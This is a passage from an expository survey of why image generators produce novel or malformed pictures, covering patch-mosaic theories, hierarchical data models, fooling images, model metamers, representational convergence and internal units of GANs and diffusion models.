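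The square patches did worst, and on faces they erased the eyes. These figures are far below the ones Kamb and Ganguli report, but the two sets are not directly comparable. Lukoianov and colleagues used a different U-Net and averages instead of medians, and their version of r² can be negative, as it was for copies on CIFAR10. Their own formula also predicted digits much less accurately than a second U-Net did, so none of these formulas fully describes what a U-Net learns.

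The two explanations are compatible. A network's design limits how far from each pixel it can use information, and the training data determines how much of that range it learns to use. Kamb and Ganguli's U-Net used information about position for faces but not for clothes, which fits this well. A ResNet limited to 17 by 17 pixels could not have learned to connect the two ends of a W wider than that, whatever data it was trained on. In the revised abstract of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects image quality, but say its main role is to capture patterns of locality already in the data.

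Levine and Weiss argue that the training data and the receptive field together do not fully determine what a network draws. Three of their U-Nets shared both but drew different pictures, because one had fewer channels and another had circular padding. A network also doesn't have to be local to avoid copying. Levine and Weiss trained simple networks that take in the whole picture at once. With 1,000 units in each hidden layer, the network copied its 1,000 training faces, but with 500 or 100 it drew new ones.

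Other evidence suggests that design often matters much less than this. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) report in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* that diffusion models with different designs often turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures if they learned from the same kind of data. This can happen even when two models learned from parts of a data set that share no images. Levine and Weiss probably saw larger differences because they used little data and changed the network until it worked badly.

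The agreement between models is evidence that a picture isn't an accident of one network's design, at least when the input is normal. It doesn't show that the models share a concept, though, because formulas based on patches can account for much of the agreement. Niedoba and colleagues improved several of these formulas by replacing hard-edged patches with weights that can vary from pixel to pixel. They adjusted the weights to imitate a trained network, which is part of the reason the improved formulas match trained networks more closely.

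### Extensions to other kinds of network

Patch matching also describes networks that do other jobs, such as restoring damaged images. The 2026 paper *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* derives a similar formula for these networks, and the resulting images also look like patchworks of training patches.

Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended the theory to discrete diffusion, in which each pixel has one of a few possible values and noise replaces some of them at random. Distance is now just the number of pixels, m, that differ between the noisy patch and a training patch:

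weight ∝ exp(−βm), with β = log(1 + αK / (1 − α)).

Here K is the number of values a pixel can take, and α is the probability that noise has left a pixel alone. With black and white pixels and α = 0.5, β is log 3, so each additional mismatch divides a patch's weight by 3. At α = 0.99, each mismatch divides it by 199, so only the closest patches have much weight.

Bechara and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 5,000 images and compared the networks' most probable value for each pixel with the formula's. For CIFAR10 images with eight possible values per pixel, the two agreed 92 per cent of the time with patches of 3 by 3 pixels, but only 82 per cent with patches of 7 by 7. There are about 134 million possible 3 by 3 patches and more than 10⁴⁴ possible 7 by 7 patches, but 5,000 CIFAR10 images contain only about 5 million patches. Larger patches are therefore much less likely to have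 a close match in the training set, so the network has to do something other than look one up.

The same problem is more obvious in masked diffusion, where noise hides pixels instead of changing them. The ideal local rule uses only training patches that match every visible pixel exactly, so it produces no output when no patch matches. Trained networks still produce one. Bechara and colleagues approximated the networks better in most cases by allowing imperfect matches, but they had to fit the tolerance to each network. The theory is therefore most reliable where the training data covers the possible patches well. Bechara and colleagues leave networks with attention to future work.

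### Textures and wrong faces

Wolfram attributed the textures in his pictures to convolution, and the ResNet with circular padding supports part of this explanation. Applying the same rule everywhere, without information about position, made its pictures more like textures, but they were still made of pen strokes from the training images. A texture can therefore reflect both the network's design and its training data, and repeated elements are no reason to choose one explanation over the other. Wolfram used the same network that draws ordinary cats, so for a lack of position information to explain his textures, the random embedding would have to have much the same effect as removing that information.

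The experiments support both the error and remix readings of wrong faces. The skin, eyes and hair look right because they resemble training patches, and the face is wrong because the network did not coordinate them over a large enough area. This can happen without the network representing a new kind of face. The same explanation could apply to the objects that nobody can identify, since a mosaic of handles, rims and shadows would look real close up without forming a recognizable object.

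Locality can also produce new pictures that are entirely correct. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained models on computer-rendered scenes with one to three objects, then asked for more objects at specified locations. A model could draw up to seven objects if its training labels gave the location of every object, but at most two if they gave the location of only one. Bradley then rebuilt the less successful model so that each part of the picture depended only on nearby pixels and nearby requested locations. With the same training images and labels, it could draw nine. Ignoring distant parts of the picture helps in these scenes because the objects are independent, but it causes faults when parts depend on each other, as the legs of a pair of trousers do.

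### Large models with attention

The theory only partly carries over to large models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, tested two transformers, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They limited attention between parts of the picture to a small window, without retraining the models, and measured how much the estimated score changed. It changed little at most noise levels, but in one critical stretch it changed a great deal, even with fairly large windows. The class label or prompt also had its greatest effect around then. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this stretch came very close to the start of generation.

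Zhang and colleagues explain the overlap with the example of a golden retriever and a golden cat, which can have similar fur but different shapes. While the animal is still undetermined, the model needs to coordinate the whole picture. After that, it can draw the nose using only the area around it. Their method probably understates how much distant information the models use, because information can still travel from window to window through the layers.

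Bradley found a similar mixture in Stable Diffusion XL. The score at each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels, but different parts of the prompt did not affect separate areas of the picture. There was some evidence that their effects were separated in the network's internal features instead. A large model can thus draw much of a picture using local rules and still have internal features for whole subjects or styles, which the patch formula lacks.

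This suggests how a random embedding could produce Wolfram's pictures. The embedding might mainly disrupt the steps that determine the overall subject, while the later, more local steps still add convincing cloth, skin and light. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary labels and prompts, so their results don't test this. An experiment could test it by switching from a normal embedding to a random one at different points in generation and recording which switches make the subject unrecognisable.

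Checking whether a picture from a large model is a mosaic would be much harder. Two billion training images, each compressed to 64 by 64 positions, contain about 8 trillion patches, and the formula compares each one with every position in the picture at every step. Searching for the sources of a finished picture would take less work, but the result would depend on the size of the patches. Almost any 3 by 3 patch of a real photograph will closely match something in a collection that large, so matches that small would not show that a picture is a mosaic. To show that, the search would have to match pieces as large as a sleeve or half a face, and match them more often than it does for photographs outside the training set.

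## Why models learn details before whole objects

Stable Diffusion's denoiser uses attention, so a narrow receptive field can't explain why the model still draws hands with too many fingers. Matthieu Wyart, Alessandro Favero, Antonio Sclocchi and other physicists have proposed that such errors occur because learning how small features fit together takes far more data than learning what the features look like.

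### An artificial grammar

In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) describe a photograph of a snow leopard as parts within parts. The animal has a head and paws, the head has ears and eyes, and these consist of edges. To study such data exactly, they use an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each object symbol has m spellings, and each spelling is a string of s part symbols. Each part also has m spellings, and so on down to the letters. A network receives only the letters. No two symbols share a spelling. The researchers choose the spellings at random once and keep them fixed.

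Here is a grammar with two levels, three symbols at each level, and two spellings of length two for each symbol:

| Symbol | Spellings |
|---|---|
| Object X | PQ, RP |
| Object Y | QQ, PR |
| Object Z | RQ, QP |
| Part P | ab, ca |
| Part Q | bb, ac |
| Part R | cb, ba |

The string "abbb" is an X, because "ab" spells P, "bb" spells Q, and PQ spells X. The pair "ca" also spells P, so "cabb" is still an X with a different detail. In "abca" both halves are correct, but they spell PP, which isn't an object. It is like a hand with five well-drawn fingers in an impossible arrangement.

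There are 81 strings of four letters. Only 36 consist of two correct pairs, and only 24 of those are objects, so a generator that had learned only the pairs would be wrong a third of the time. The error rate is much higher with more levels. With four levels, six symbols per level and four spellings per symbol, only about 6 per cent of the strings with correct pairs obey all the rules.

### Adding noise to a photograph and removing it

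Sclocchi and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and added noise to them, stopping at a chosen step of a 1,000-step process. A diffusion model trained without category labels then removed the noise. When they had added a little noise to a photograph of a leopard, the model produced a leopard with slightly different eyes. When they had added more, it produced another animal with some of the leopard's features, such as a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, or a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another case, a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

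These examples could be coincidences, so the researchers also used the internal activations of an image classifier to compare 10,000 photographs with their restored versions. Around step 500, the similarity of the classifier's final category scores dropped sharply, while activations in its early layers, which respond to small local features, changed gradually. Beyond that point, the early layers still matched best. The researchers had subtracted each unit's average activation, so this similarity was more than what all photographs have in common.

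The grammar explains why the category changes so abruptly. Suppose that every symbol has a spelling of length two, and that the denoiser gives the correct symbol at one level a probability of p. It then gives the correct pair a probability of p². The remaining 1 − p² is spread over wrong pairs, but the grammar allows only a fraction f of all pairs, so the denoiser can rule out the rest. With a very large alphabet, the probability of the correct symbol at the next level up is about

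p² / [p² + f(1 − p²)].

If f is 1/4, the threshold is p = 1/3. A probability of 40 per cent at the bottom rises to 98 per cent after ten levels, while one of 25 per cent falls below 1 per cent after five. A small change in the noise can therefore determine whether the object survives, even though it makes the letters only slightly harder to recover.

This calculation assumes a perfect denoiser that knows all the rules. Even that model would produce a new object with pieces of an old one, so such an object is not a sign of failure.

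An abrupt change of category does not prove that images have a hierarchy, because data made of separate clusters also produces one without any reuse of parts, as Favero notes in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025). *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* by Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) provides a more specific test. If changing one high-level symbol alters everything below it, neighbouring regions should change together, and the largest blocks of change should appear near the noise level at which the category changes. The researchers divided each picture into 49 patches and measured which ones changed together. The blocks were largest at 60 to 70 per cent of the full noising process, about where the category changed in that model. In text, they peaked at seven or eight tokens when about 60 per cent of the tokens were hidden. In artificial data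 with long-range correlations but no hierarchy, the blocks kept growing as the noise increased.

### How much data each level needs

These experiments used trained models, which determine the object first when they generate a picture and fill in the details later. Models learn in the opposite order, starting with the details. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on different numbers of strings from a grammar, then checked 1,024 generated strings for mistakes at each level of the grammar. With little training data, the generated strings followed only the lowest-level rules. With more data, they also followed the rules at the next level, and so on up to the level of whole objects.

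The number of training strings needed for level ℓ, counted from the bottom, grows as m^(ℓ+1), where m is the number of spellings each symbol has. If every symbol has eight spellings, each level takes about eight times as much data as the one below it.

The reason is that a network has to discover the parts from letters alone. In the small grammar above, "ab" and "ca" both spell P, so they tend to occur beside the same neighbours, and a network can group them on that basis. To do so, it has to distinguish real correlations from accidents of the sample. With v symbols at each level and P training strings, the two sizes are roughly

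real correlation ≈ 1 / √(v³m^(ℓ+2)), accidental correlation ≈ 1 / √(v²mP).

They are equal when P = v × m^(ℓ+1). With 32 symbols and eight spellings, P is about 16,000 strings for the second level, 131,000 for the third and a million for the fourth, up to a constant factor. A four-level grammar of that size has about 10¹⁵ correct strings, so a network can learn to produce new ones after seeing a tiny fraction of them.

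Favero and colleagues also looked for these groups inside the network. They replaced spellings with synonyms, such as "ab" with "ca", and found that the network's deeper activations gradually stopped responding to these changes as training data increased. The network began to follow the rules of one level just as it became insensitive to synonyms one level down. A network can therefore form categories that nobody has labelled, which is part of what Wolfram suggests. But these categories correspond to regularities in the data, so a malformed string such as "abca" belongs to none of them, even if its pieces are valid.

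### Tests on text and images

Favero and colleagues tested whether real data behaves the same way by training a diffusion model for text on about 10 billion tokens from web pages. After 100 million tokens, it produced sequences such as "allow price Zha Tampa usually Pages". After a billion, it could write "But this way you became organic, changed someone else 2019s", in which neighbouring words fit together but the sentence makes no sense. By the end, it could write whole clauses that made sense, though they didn't form a story. The distance over which words were correlated grew throughout training.

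They also trained a U-Net with attention on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures. It first produced textures, then broad areas of colour with vague structures. After 10,000 training steps, or about 1.3 million examples, it drew object-like shapes and parts that didn't form a consistent whole. Its final pictures were mostly coherent scenes. When the generated pictures were fed to another image classifier, their features matched those of real pictures first in the early layers and later in the deeper ones. This is weaker evidence than the grammar provides, because the deeper layers take their input from the early ones and may need correct textures before they can respond normally.

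Pictures generated midway through training resemble the indeterminate images on Artbreeder, though nobody asked viewers to describe the training pictures. They also suggest a reason for Hertzmann's "Uncanny Ridge". A poor generator makes textures, a better one makes parts without a whole, and a good one makes recognisable objects.

Another theory predicts almost the opposite order. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) show that simple linear denoisers first learn the patterns with the most variance, such as the broad layout of light and dark. A pattern with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn. They suggest that models draw finger joints badly because training stops before the models have learned such fine details. In their experiments, fully connected networks behaved as the theory predicts,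 but convolutional U-Nets learned small patches first and learned many patterns at nearly the same time.

The two theories are partly about different things. A model could learn the average brightness of a face early and take much longer to learn that the two eyes should match. But the theories predict different faults in hands. If fine detail is the problem, each finger should look wrong, whereas if composition is the problem, the fingers should look right but there should be too many or too few. The hands that Aithal and colleagues generated were sharp but had up to eight fingers, which fits the second prediction better.

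### When a network can see everything

In Kamb and Ganguli's local score theory, a network makes mistakes because its receptive field covers only part of the image. The receptive fields of Favero and colleagues' networks covered the whole string or picture, and their text model was a transformer, so their mistakes must have another cause. More data should help a network that has not yet learned the higher rules, but it can't help a network whose receptive field is too small to apply them.

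But more data doesn't always help, as *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) shows. Each training image had four handwritten digits, and the top two always had the same sum as the bottom two, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. The researchers left 200 of the 670 possible combinations out of training. A U-Net with attention drew clear digits, but only 20.6 per cent of its pictures had equal sums. A transformer reached about 90 per cent, almost entirely by repeating combinations it had seen. Correct new combinations made up less than 0.5 per cent of either network's output.

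Lu and colleagues then measured which parts of the noisy picture affected the denoising of the top left digit. In the U-Net, more than 75 per cent of the effect came from that digit's own quarter throughout training. The transformer started out the same way, and began to use the other quarters only when it started to memorise.

In another test, every training image had a row of brackets with an even number of each kind. Any two brackets in such a row are independent, so a network can't detect the rule from anything less than the entire row. For rows of 16, the generated images followed the rule only half the time, as random rows would. The artificial grammar is easier to learn because each level produces weak correlations that a network can detect. Real objects are probably harder to learn than the grammar but easier than the brackets. Favero points out that the grammar has a perfectly regular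 structure, while natural language branches irregularly and depends on context.

### Subjects that are rare in training

The theory suggests that a model should draw convincing surfaces and details for a rare subject but assemble them wrongly. Metal, glass and rubber appear in pictures of many things, so a model sees plenty of examples of each. An unusual machine made of them may appear in only a few hundred pictures, too few for the model to learn how its parts fit together.

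Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The closest experiment is in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, where Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) made some spellings in the grammar much rarer than others. As their models began to memorise the 20,000 training strings, they used common spellings too often and rare ones too seldom. Models trained on 10,000 photographs of celebrities went through a similar stage, producing too many faces with common attributes. A rare subject may therefore fail to appear at all. The study measured copying and frequency, but not whether strings with rare spellings were more often wrong as wholes.

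Research on rare categories has found several other kinds of failure. In *CORAL*, Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) report that rare categories overlap with common ones at the narrowest layer of a U-Net and take on their features. Both the imbalance between categories and the small number of examples contributed to this, so the number of examples alone does not fully explain it. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) shows a standard diffusion model producing pictures very close to its few training images of a rare category. These pictures may still be well composed.

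Unusual prompts can produce the reverse of the predicted fault, a whole object with a requested detail missing. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 on requests such as a smiling rose, and the model drew a complete rose without the smile. When a prompt names a familiar object, the model apparently defaults to the object's usual form. R2F, a method that steers the model towards unusual attributes, produced more of them but also distorted objects such as bicycles.

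The variety of examples may matter as much as their number. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained models on pictures with four shapes and eight colours, then asked them for combinations missing from training. Training on more of the possible combinations helped more than adding pictures of the same ones. Models might therefore generate a rare subject photographed in many arrangements better than a more common one that always looks the same.

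A direct test would remove most pictures of one category from a training set but keep other categories with the same materials and parts. People could judge small crops of the generated pictures separately from the whole pictures. If the theory is right, the crops should look almost as good as before, while the whole pictures should look much worse. Wolfram's random embeddings are a more extreme case, since the denoiser had no training examples for them. The formula for the amount of data needed can't predict what the denoiser will do with these embeddings.

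## Images that networks recognise and people do not

A network may recognise something in a picture that people find meaningless. This is hard to check with image generators, because they output pictures rather than descriptions. It is easier with recognition networks, or classifiers, which take in a picture and output a confidence for each category they have learned, such as "starfish". Classifiers did not make any of the pictures in the earlier sections, and their training involves no denoising. But they use the same convolutions and attention layers as generators, and they too can respond strongly to pictures that people find meaningless. It is also easy to test one classifier's strange pictures on others. If such a picture contains a real regularity that people have overlooked, other networks trained on the same photographs should respond to it as well.

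### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred pictures using AlexNet, a classifier that had learned 1,000 categories from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Their software made random changes to pictures and kept, for each category, the picture that AlexNet assigned to it with the most confidence. Some runs started from random pixels. In others, a small network of mathematical functions drew each picture from the coordinates of its pixels. This method tends to produce regular patterns such as stripes.

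It was hard to breed static that the classifier labelled with high confidence. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across categories was only 22 per cent, though it reached at least 99 per cent in 45 of them. Regular patterns reached a median of 88 per cent after 5,000 rounds, and many scored above 99.99 per cent. People would not have recognised these patterns, but could often see the connection once they knew the category. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many patterns repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned small and medium-sized features better than the overall structure of objects. Generators with limited training data also learn such features better than overall structure.

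They then tested the regular patterns on other classifiers. A second AlexNet, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same label as the first to 64 per cent of them. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreed on about 17 to 21 per cent of the patterns made for one or the other. With 1,000 categories, random guessing would produce about 0.1 per cent agreement, so the networks had learned some of the same features. But the two AlexNets gave the same label with at least 99 per cent confidence to only 6 per cent of the patterns. The features that the networks shared seem to have been things like red stitching, which people can name.

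### Why high confidence is weak evidence

A classifier calculates a number z for each category and converts these numbers into confidences that add up to 100 per cent:

confidence in a category = e^z / Σ e^z,

where the sum runs over all the categories. AlexNet has no category for "none of these", so if static gives "lion" a z well above the rest, the confidence in "lion" will be close to 100 per cent.

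Training doesn't prevent this. A classifier learns boundaries between categories, and as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the region on the "lion" side of a boundary can be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs of lions. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved more generally that networks built from ReLUs, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero, almost always give high confidence far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes the mechanism. Multiplying every number in an input by a larger and larger factor t eventually makes the network behave like a single linear formula, so the gaps between the z values grow in proportion to t.

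Suppose there are two categories and the gap between their scores is 0.5t, where t is the factor by which the input is scaled up. Confidence in the leading category is 62 per cent at t = 1, 99.3 per cent at t = 10 and 99.995 per cent at t = 20, although only the scale of the input has changed. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence can't grow without bound for real pictures, because pixel values have an upper limit. The theorem therefore doesn't fully explain the fooling images, but it shows that a classifier can be very confident about an input for reasons unrelated to the input's content.

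The designers of a classifier can also add an extra category that, given the right mathematical form, dominates for images far from the training data. Nguyen and colleagues tried the simpler method of retraining AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images in a category of their own. AlexNet's median confidence in newly bred patterns fell from 88 to 12 per cent. The same method failed for a classifier of handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining.

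Agreement between networks is better evidence than a single network's confidence, but only if nobody has searched for pictures that produce it. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns to raise the average confidence of three networks at once, and reached at least 90 per cent in 231 categories. A fair test therefore has to use networks that played no part in making the picture.

### Matching a network's activations

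A metamer in human vision is a stimulus that looks identical to a physically different one. A mixture of red and green light, for example, can look the same as pure yellow light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for neural networks. They recorded a network's activations, A, at one layer while it processed a photograph. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels over 24,000 steps, without changing the network, to minimise

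|A − A′| / |A|,

where A′ stands for the activations that the adjusted picture produces. Each layer depends only on the one before it, so a picture that matches the photograph at one layer also matches it at every later layer and gets the same label. Nothing else in the procedure makes the picture resemble the photograph. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched much better than those of random pairs of training images and the network gave it the right label.

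The experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bears, boats and clocks. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, then chose one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6 per cent of the time. People in an earlier laboratory version identified 89 per cent of ordinary photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

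Feather and colleagues tested ten standard classifiers, five of them trained on unusually large collections of images. They also tested networks trained without category labels, a version of AlexNet that blurs its activations before shrinking them, and adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training repeatedly finds small changes to a training picture that would alter its label, then trains the network to give the original label anyway. For most networks, metamers from early layers looked much like the original photograph and people recognised them easily. The differences appeared later:

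| Type of network | Metamers from middle layers | Metamers from the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Recognition declines steadily | Near chance |
| Trained without labels | Sometimes better than standard | Near chance |
| AlexNet with blurring | Much better than standard | Little better than standard |
| Adversarially trained | Better than standard | Better than standard, but well below photographs |

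Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no detectable pattern. Training networks on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which makes them rely less on texture, didn't make the metamers easier for people to recognise. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results, with late metamers that sounded like noise.

### Other networks fail too

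A metamer that looks like noise but produces the same activations as a picture of a dog might contain some sign of a dog that people can't see. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each network's metamers to all the other networks for the same sense, vision or hearing. The other networks generally failed to recognise metamers made from the late layers of a standard network. Across 219 layers of the vision networks, the proportion of metamers that people recognised correlated strongly with the proportion that other networks recognised.

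This is evidence against a visual vocabulary that networks share and people lack. If there were one, other networks should have recognised many of the pictures that people could not. Feather and colleagues conclude instead that each network has its own invariances, meaning changes to a picture that leave the network's activations the same. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a classifier reduces them to 1,000. A huge number of different pictures must therefore produce the same output, and training determines only how the network handles photographs.

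A toy example shows how two networks can give the same output for every photograph but different outputs for a metamer. Suppose that a picture has some content, c, and that each network also responds to a feature that the other ignores. Network A outputs c + a, and network B outputs c + b. In photographs a and b are always 0, so both networks output c. Now take a photograph with c = 10 and make a metamer for A, starting with everything at 0 and adjusting the picture until A outputs 10. Raising c and raising a have the same effect on A's output, so the procedure raises both equally and stops when each is 5. B outputs only 5 for this picture, because b is still 0.

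Adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size had no such benefit. Adversarial training apparently removed some of the network's quirks rather than adding new ones, because new quirks would not have helped other networks recognise the metamers. The effect doesn't simply depend on how well a network resists adversarial changes, since this resistance didn't significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were across 25 adversarially trained networks.

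People might have private quirks too, but nobody can yet check by making metamers for an individual brain. Feather and colleagues think the improvement from adversarial training is evidence that quirks are not an unavoidable part of recognition. The experiment shows that networks don't share a hidden way of recognising dogs. A more important limitation for the question of unnamed concepts is that it could not have detected a category that people don't have, because every metamer started from a photograph of something familiar and every answer was one of 16 familiar categories.

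### Newer networks and metamers for several networks

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, confirmed that late metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, then matched the activations of several networks at once. With four convolutional networks, even late metamers showed recognisable objects. The toy example predicts this. If a metamer has to match four networks with different quirks, c affects all four outputs but each quirk affects only one, so c rises four times as fast. c ends at 8 and each quirk at 2, and a fifth network with a different quirk outputs 8. The convolutional networks therefore had in common largely what people can also see.

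Matching four transformers together did not produce recognisable late metamers. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks often mislabelled. The study used other networks to score the pictures, so we don't know how often people would have recognised them.

CLIP, the network that supplies Stable Diffusion's text embeddings, also has a part that processes pictures. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reconstructed 100 photographs from the outputs of CLIP and of DINO, a vision network trained without labels. Reconstructions from the standard versions looked like noise. Reconstructions from adversarially trained CLIP models were closer to the originals than those from standard CLIP, as measured by DINO. Adversarial training also brought DINO's reconstructions closer to the originals, as measured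 by CLIP models.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for pictures that differed as much as possible from a reference picture while preserving the response of one output unit, such as the one for "cup". An image generator produced the candidates, which ruled out plain static. Twenty-five people recognised the pictures more often when the search used an adversarially trained network, but this advantage shrank when the search maximised differences in deep layers instead of differences in pixels. Adversarial training may therefore remove quirks mainly from the kinds of variation it covers.

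Networks of similar design also share some quirks, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of real content than agreement between very different networks. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) sorted 80 classifiers into 15 families by design and fitted each one to predict people's brain responses to photographs. They then made 9,000 pictures, each designed so that one family would predict the same responses to it as to a photograph. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs, the average error was 0.09 within that family and 0.41 for other families. The pattern of which families' pictures worked for which other families was highly consistent from one set of photographs to another. The study didn't ask people to identify the pictures, and fitting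 all the networks to the same brain data may have made them more alike.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Other research seems to point in the opposite direction. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on the same statistical model of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. To test it, researchers give pictures to a vision model and matching texts to a language model. For each picture-text pair, they list the ten other pairs with the most similar activations in each model. The score is the fraction that appears on both lists. If three pairs appear on both lists for a lighthouse picture, its score is 0.3. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01.

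*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Some similarity measures rise by chance when models use more numbers to represent each item. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items so that pictures and texts no longer matched, then counting only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

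Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between one global measure, which compares the similarities among all the items, and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely in which items are close together, but not in how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

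The global claim may still hold. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer models continue to converge as long as the captions are clean and informative. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that measured similarity may partly reflect spurious correlations and doesn't establish what the representations are about.

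### Do the two results conflict?

The findings on convergence and metamers mostly don't conflict, because they concern different pictures. Tests of convergence use real pictures and texts, while metamers are synthetic pictures that can be very unlike anything in the training data. In the toy example, every photograph has the same neighbours in both networks, yet a metamer made for one network fails on the other. Convergence on real pictures therefore doesn't imply that networks will represent static, or the pictures Wolfram made from random embeddings, in similar ways.

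The results would conflict if the Platonic hypothesis meant that capable networks come to treat every possible picture the same way as each other. Metamers rule that out for the networks in these experiments, including the five classifiers trained on larger collections. Much larger models might still reach such agreement. A direct test would be to make metamers for vision models of increasing size and check whether other networks recognise them more often as the models share more neighbours.

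Vision models agree only partly with one another, even on ordinary photographs. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compared how vision models judge the similarity of objects, before any fitting to human judgements, and found that correlations between models were typically 0.2 to 0.5.

Convergence between vision and language models is also poor evidence for unnamed concepts, since text can probably convey whatever a vision model shares with a model trained on text. Features that vision models share only with each other are a better place to look. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found much closer agreement between models of the same kind than between vision and language models. Some of the difference could come from visual regularities that captions never describe, but it could also come from short captions or from quirks shared by similar designs.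 *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) introduces a measure of how consistently each dimension of a model's representation recurs in other models. If a dimension recurred in networks of very different designs, and people could not describe it after seeing many examples, it would be a much stronger candidate for an unnamed concept than any fooling image. Researchers could apply the same test to features inside generators.

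## Whether image models have internal features without names

In 2025 Wolfram suggested that networks contain clusters of activations for which people have no words. To look for them in an image generator, researchers need a way to divide its activations into features that each respond to one kind of content, and a way to tell whether an unnamed feature is a concept or just something nobody can make sense of.

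### Switching units off and on

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied GANs trained on photographs of churches, kitchens and other scenes. Each layer of these networks has many units, and each unit is a small grid of numbers covering the whole picture. The researchers marked where a unit was most active and compared that area with the areas that a separate program had labelled as trees, tables or sofas. They scored the match by intersection over union, or IoU:

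IoU = area covered by both / area covered by either.

One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

Bau and colleagues tested whether such units cause the objects they match by setting groups of them to zero or forcing them on. Switching off the tree units removed trees from pictures of churches but left the buildings intact. Forcing them on elsewhere in a picture made trees appear there. These results are easier to interpret than Wolfram's removal of whole modules, because Bau and colleagues chose the units for their effect on one object.

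Many units did not match an object. Individual units in the first layer matched almost nothing, while those in the late layers matched materials, edges and colours. Some units produced visible faults. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) reports that Bau and colleagues found these by looking at the pictures that activated each unit most strongly and labelling the unit normal or faulty. Switching off the faulty units made the pictures much better. A unit without a name can therefore have a reliable effect on the picture and still be a defect.

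### Describing a concept in other words

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, started from concepts that already have names and asked what Stable Diffusion associates with them. For each concept, they generated 100 pictures from a prompt such as "a snake". They then looked for a weighted mixture of other words that could replace the concept in the prompt:

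new embedding = α₁ × word₁ + α₂ × word₂ + … + α₅₀ × word₅₀.

A small network assigned a weight to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Training adjusted the weights until the denoiser could use the weighted mixture of tokens to estimate the noise in the 100 pictures. The researchers then kept the 50 tokens with the largest weights. To explain a single picture, they removed tokens one at a time and kept only those whose removal changed its content.

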